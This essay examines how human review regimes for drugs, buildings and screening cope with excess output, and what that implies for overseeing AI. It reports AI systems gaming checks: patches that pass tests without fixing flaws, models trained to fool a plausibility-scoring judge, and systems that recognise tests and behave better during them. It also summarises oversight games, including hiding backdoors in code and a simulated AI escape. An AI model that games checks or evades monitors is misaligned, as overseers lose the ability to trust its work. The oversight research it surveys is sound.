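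Companies can also rely too much on AI. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to write drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate quality control. This single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

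A good AI check makes faults rarer in the designs that a human then reviews. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 designs are faulty. At the rates in the experiment, a human reviewer working alone would miss 160 of them, or 16%. If an AI check first removes 900 of the faulty designs, about 1% of the remaining designs are faulty, and with faults that rare the human would miss 30 of the last 100, or 30%. The combination lets through far fewer faulty designs than the human alone, but nearly twice as many as the 16 expected if the human still missed 16%.

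The effect may be weaker for reviewers who can take their time. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of the misses came from pressing a button too quickly, and that people caught these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. An engineer reviewing a building can go back to an earlier page, but probably won't with only four hours for the whole design.

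### Seeded errors, first opinions and rotation

One remedy is to plant faults so that reviewers encounter them more often. Airport security systems do this by inserting images of fake weapons into scans of real bags. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave volunteers short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. Between these bursts, when targets were rare, the volunteers kept finding a larger share of them.

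Planted faults also help estimate how many real faults reviewers miss. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults and 35 real ones, they are catching about 70%, so the design probably has around 50 real faults. With only 20 planted faults, the 95% range is wide, at roughly 40 to 77. The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful if the person planting them tends to overlook the same kinds of fault as the reviewers. Someone also has to check that every planted fault has been removed before anyone builds the design.

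Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own opinion before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first, by having 199 people choose ingredients for healthier meals. Participants who were made to think first accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who just saw the AI's answer with an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so busy staff might try to avoid using them.

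Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a further drawback in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task, but forming an opinion first seems to make people more stubborn as well as more independent. Having reviewers judge first would be most useful where wrongly passing a design is much worse than asking the applicant an unnecessary question.

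Rotating reviewers between tasks is meant to counter the loss of attention during repetitive work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested a related idea in a trial in Britain's national breast screening programme, where two people read each mammogram. For some batches, the second reader went through the cases in the opposite order, so that the two would be tired at different points. Among nearly 1.2 million women, the readers detected cancer in 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. The batches were short, typically about 35 cases, so fatigue might matter more over a full day of reviewing.

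Rotation, in which each reviewer handles some submissions without AI, may be more useful for preserving skills. Athni warns that reviewers who rely on AI summaries could lose the ability to judge the original evidence, and Schweidtmann and Demeyer worry that junior engineers will no longer learn from routine checking. Rotation would keep reviewers in practice and let the regulator compare the faults they find with and without AI.

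## What these regimes teach about overseeing AI that produces more than people can check

AI developers face a harder version of the reviewer's problem, because an AI system's work may be both too plentiful for its supervisors to read and too difficult for them to judge. Researchers call methods for supervising such systems scalable oversight. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the aim is to let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks a side. In self-critique, a model looks for flaws in its own output so its supervisor only has to confirm them. Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a smaller model can check.

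These methods depend on work being easier to check than to produce, which is plainly not true in some cases. Rentosertib's designers took 18 months to get from a target to a molecule, but testing it in people will take years.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in a 2022 essay that checking work is usually easier than producing it. People can tell which of two phones is better without being able to build either, and reviewing a paper takes far less work than doing the research. The case is strongest in mathematics, where software can check every step of a formal proof. As *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) puts it, "a proof checker cannot be flattered". An AI system can therefore train on the proofs that pass without learning to write convincing nonsense.

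John Wentworth, an independent researcher, objected the same year that this intuition comes from problems whose answers happen to be easy to check. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Similarly, an engineer can make an aircraft bracket safe by making it thick and solid, but showing that someone else's hollow, branching bracket is safe may take testing hundreds of metal samples. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing another person's 200-line script can take more concentration than writing one, because the reviewer first has to reconstruct the author's reasoning.

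AI can produce more designs than people can check, even where Leike is right that checking each one is easier than producing it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that a better generator produces many more plausible results with little extra effort, while someone has to apply a better check to each result separately. Suppose checking a design takes a tenth of the work of producing it by hand. If AI then multiplies the number of designs by 100, checking them all takes ten times as much work as producing the original designs did.

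Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) accepts that judging a given answer is typically easier than producing one, but points out that writing the specification is also a production task. When language models had to list every acceptable answer, they left some out without warning. Engineers have the same difficulty listing the loads a design must withstand, and a check against an incomplete list can give the wrong result even if it is quick and easy to run.

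### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the supervised system outgrows its supervisor. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get past oversight and another tries to stop it. In one game, a model hides a fault in a working program and the overseer has to spot it. The researchers used the win rates to give each model a rating in each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is

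*P* = 1/(1 + 10ᵈ)

where *d* is the other model's lead in rating points divided by 400. With a 400-point lead, the overseer wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

The team took each model's general ability from a public leaderboard, and a model's rating in a game can differ from that score. They fitted curves to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

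| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate's 51.7% looks much the best, but it may be little better than guessing, since a judge who guessed between two sides would be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters did not become harder to judge. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers and their own answers, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that these biases matter in debates.

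Developers might bridge a large gap in ability between overseer and AI in stages, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so adding stages can lower the overall chance of success. Suppose an overseer and opponent of equal ability are evenly matched, and their ratings in the oversight game rise in step with general ability. One 400-point stage then succeeds 9% of the time, but two 200-point stages both succeed only 6% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, oversight across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time with one stage, 58% with two and 52% with four.

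These results come from games between models that newer ones have long since surpassed, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for any real system. The staged calculation is more useful because it shows how much depends on giving the overseer an advantage at the start. Euro NCAP gives itself such an advantage by making carmakers commit to their predictions before the sled test.

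### A proof that computers could check

Mathematicians had an even larger advantage on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line every ten seconds for 1,600 hours a year would take about 30 years.

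Nobody had to check the proof by hand, because it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the hypothesis's formal statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, some written by independent teams and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy that could not execute any malicious code in the original files.

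*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and showed that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein is also writing a human-readable account with the help of AI. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen necessary steps unproved in ordinary mathematical terms. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true well before they could follow the argument.

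The people who vetted the statement did a small but essential part of the checking. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes from the formal version that a computer checks. If the two differ, the computer can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. A 2026 project by Rammal and colleagues used AI to translate 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning, and many of the translated statements turned out to be wrong.

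Drug and building regulators have no equivalent of the Mathlib statement. Nobody can write "safe for people with scarred lungs" in a form that a computer could prove about a molecule. Parts of the work come closer, such as showing that a beam meets a stated stress limit in a stated model, but someone still has to test whether the model matches the real beam.

### Software flaws that outran repair

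In software security, AI has produced far more findings than people can deal with. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to use its strongest models to find flaws in widely used programs. It reports many of these flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. Anthropic's published running count stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
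| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws directly to maintainers, without the firms checking them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower count of 217 fixed and 4,866 more reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the flaws Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Maintainers had therefore fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them.

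Poireault's figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck calculates that between 8 September and 2 November Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. The backlog was clearly growing, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the reports were only weeks old and the ledger misses some patches.

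Reviewers also disagree about how good the findings are. The security firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but this rate covers only a sixth of all candidates and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

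AI could help with the repairs, but its patches need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex flaws. Few of the patches fully worked. Some passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause, and others changed how the program behaved. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the researchers chose hard cases, so these results are weak evidence about how well current models handle routine fixes.

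Companies that repair their own software seem to have coped better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These examples make Anthropic's product look good, but the difference is plausible because the companies have paid staff who know the code.

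In the Riemann case, the checkers only had to check whether a proof was valid, and nobody had to change anything afterwards. A software maintainer has to reproduce a flaw, decide how much it matters, and fix it without breaking the program for its users. Computers can reproduce flaws fairly well, but judging and fixing them depends on what the software is for.

### Which approval practices carry over

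Requiring applicants to prove that a design is sound works when a weak application takes more time or money to prepare than to review. A drug company must pay for animal studies before it can ask to start a trial, but an AI-written bug report takes almost no effort to send. According to KIberblick, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, described in May how hours of checking reduced five supposedly confirmed flaws to one minor one. Since late October, curl has required people to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly because it was receiving so many.

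The receiver can shift the work back to the sender by demanding evidence that a computer can check, such as a Lean proof or an input that reliably triggers the flaw. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search for flaws and cross-checks each finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. This is its own count and covers only 15 projects, but the rate is far above Anthropic's. For AI decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, such evidence often doesn't exist, and a language model can write a persuasive justification for either answer.

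Approving a whole family of products works only if its members share whatever determines whether they fail. Brackets from the same printer share a metal and a process. Programs written by the same AI model may share little beyond the model, and approving a drug-design platform has the same weakness. The approach works much better for the checker. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs, based on standard set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. Mathematicians who trust such a checker can use it on every later proof, whichever AI wrote it.

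Reviewers can match scrutiny to risk, as EASA does when it sets its level of involvement, if someone can judge the risk before examining the work in detail. This is often possible for code, because an engineer can see whether a program handles payments or only changes the colour of a page. The AI's own rating is a poor substitute for that judgement. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When nine findings in ten are rated urgent, the rating doesn't help anyone decide what to read first. Agents are harder to classify than finished code, because an agent that starts on a harmless task may take a risky step halfway through. Companies could base scrutiny on an agent's permissions, which they control, rather than on the task it was given.

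Committing to results before a test is easy with AI output because it is digital. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can later check that the details have not changed. A withdrawn finding keeps its entry, so outsiders could count 419 withdrawals by November. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so a sceptic should count only from that day. Commitment also fails if the answer is already available. An AI system could try hundreds of analyses on an existing dataset and register the one that worked, so researchers would have to register the analysis before collecting the data.

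Random tests work when any case might be drawn and nobody can change the product after the draw. Finished code and papers meet this condition. A company could have its engineers examine 299 randomly chosen code changes from the previous month, and the AI could not improve those changes after the draw. Testing a running AI system is less reliable, because the system may behave differently during a test.

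Regulators can safely approve a product on incomplete evidence only if they can notice harm and stop it by withdrawing approval. AI-written code is easier to withdraw than steel equipment. Schweidtmann and Demeyer point out that engineers can often undo a faulty software release within minutes, whereas a factory may already have built a wrongly specified vessel. But a patch protects only the users who install it, and nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. Wrong research results are also hard to withdraw once other work relies on them, and a patient wrongly refused treatment may not be able to wait for a correction.

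### Where AI differs from an approved product

Unlike a steel beam, an AI system may recognise a test and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's engine software did. Suppose that a system misbehaves in 1 ordinary task in 100, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in only 1 test in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, testers would need 2,995 tests, compared with 299 if it recognised none, and no number would be enough if it recognised them all.

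Supervisors can partly avoid this by examining a random sample of the system's real work, where there is no test to recognise. They would find faults only after the work is done, so sampling suits reversible work.

Most approved products also stay the same. A drug has the same structure in every batch, while each new version of an AI model needs new evidence. Customers can insist on a frozen version, but then they miss improvements and security fixes.

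The hardest difference to deal with is that training can produce errors that look right to the checker. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes how a judge that sees only an answer tends to score its plausibility. A model trained to satisfy such a judge may get more and more of its answers accepted without getting more of them right. The experiments showed this with small models on school mathematics, even though most of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged. Researchers disagree about the cause. Kenton and colleagues found that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model, which would mean that oversight deteriorates as systems get stronger. If the judge's own quality matters more than this gap, a better judge would help however capable the model was.

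Even without deliberate training against a judge, AI output can pass a check and still be wrong. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that AI-written research code may run while implementing the wrong algorithm. A tired reviewer who sees it run may not check further. Drug trials are much less exposed to this problem because they measure a drug's effects in patients.

Lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to check their own work. People can sue a company that uses an AI system, though not the system itself, so liability should still have some effect when a bank's AI refuses a loan. Liability has less effect where nobody can trace the harm, and it does little for open-source maintainers, who usually have no contract with the people sending them reports.

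AI systems are easier to test than aircraft in one respect. A developer can copy an AI system and run it thousands of times from the same starting point, while a manufacturer breaks a full-size wing once, at great expense. Testers can also change one detail at a time and see what difference it makes, which no drug regulator can do with a patient. This helps a great deal in finding ordinary mistakes, but it does not help with a system that recognises all the tests.

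### Slower generation or faster checks

When checking falls behind, people can either produce less or try to check faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out plans to do some of both. For flaws reported from January 2027, the company will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days before it publishes any other, which pushes them to work faster. It argues that other AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so the flaws no longer stay secret for long. It also says it will agree on a "sustainable pace" with maintainers before sending many findings to one project, which limits how much work they receive.

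*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to slow the generation of AI work. The supply of AI labour can grow like industrial output, while oversight depends on people and grows much more slowly. In the paper's model, the share of work that people can verify therefore eventually falls to zero. Using AI to check AI might hide this decline. If the checking AI shares errors with the AI it checks, more work would appear to be verified while the true error rate rose. Slower generation would give people time to find out how reliable their automated checks are.

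People who would rather invest in checking than hold back can point to computing. Tschand and colleagues found that engineers adopt AI tools in software and chip design where they can verify the results, and that a more capable model is not enough by itself. Holding back also does harm, because patients wait longer for drugs and attackers keep searching for flaws while defenders slow down. The Riemann proof is the best evidence that people need not do the checking themselves, since computers verified in a day what would have taken a person decades.

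Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the work a computer can judge. The forecast that verification will dwindle to nothing assumes that computers can't judge much of the work. That assumption is wrong for formal proofs but roughly right, for now, for whether a drug helps patients. Most code falls in between, because some of its properties can be proved and others depend on what its users want.

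Faster checks can also just move the bottleneck to the next step. Anthropic writes in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. If tomorrow the security firms could review every remaining candidate that Anthropic has not already reported directly, and they confirmed the same share as before, maintainers would receive about 27,000 more reports. Maintainers have patched 629 so far. Money spent on validation would do little for security unless someone also paid for repairs.

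Slowing generation is not always necessary either. JetZero can run a million aircraft designs without burdening the FAA, because it will submit only one. Limiting submissions protects reviewers without restricting the designer's search. This works only if there is a step between producing something and using it. An AI agent that changes a live database or decides a benefits claim has no such step, unless its operator adds one by holding risky actions until someone has checked them. Agents would then take those actions no faster than their checkers could review them, but could work at full speed on anything that is easy to undo.
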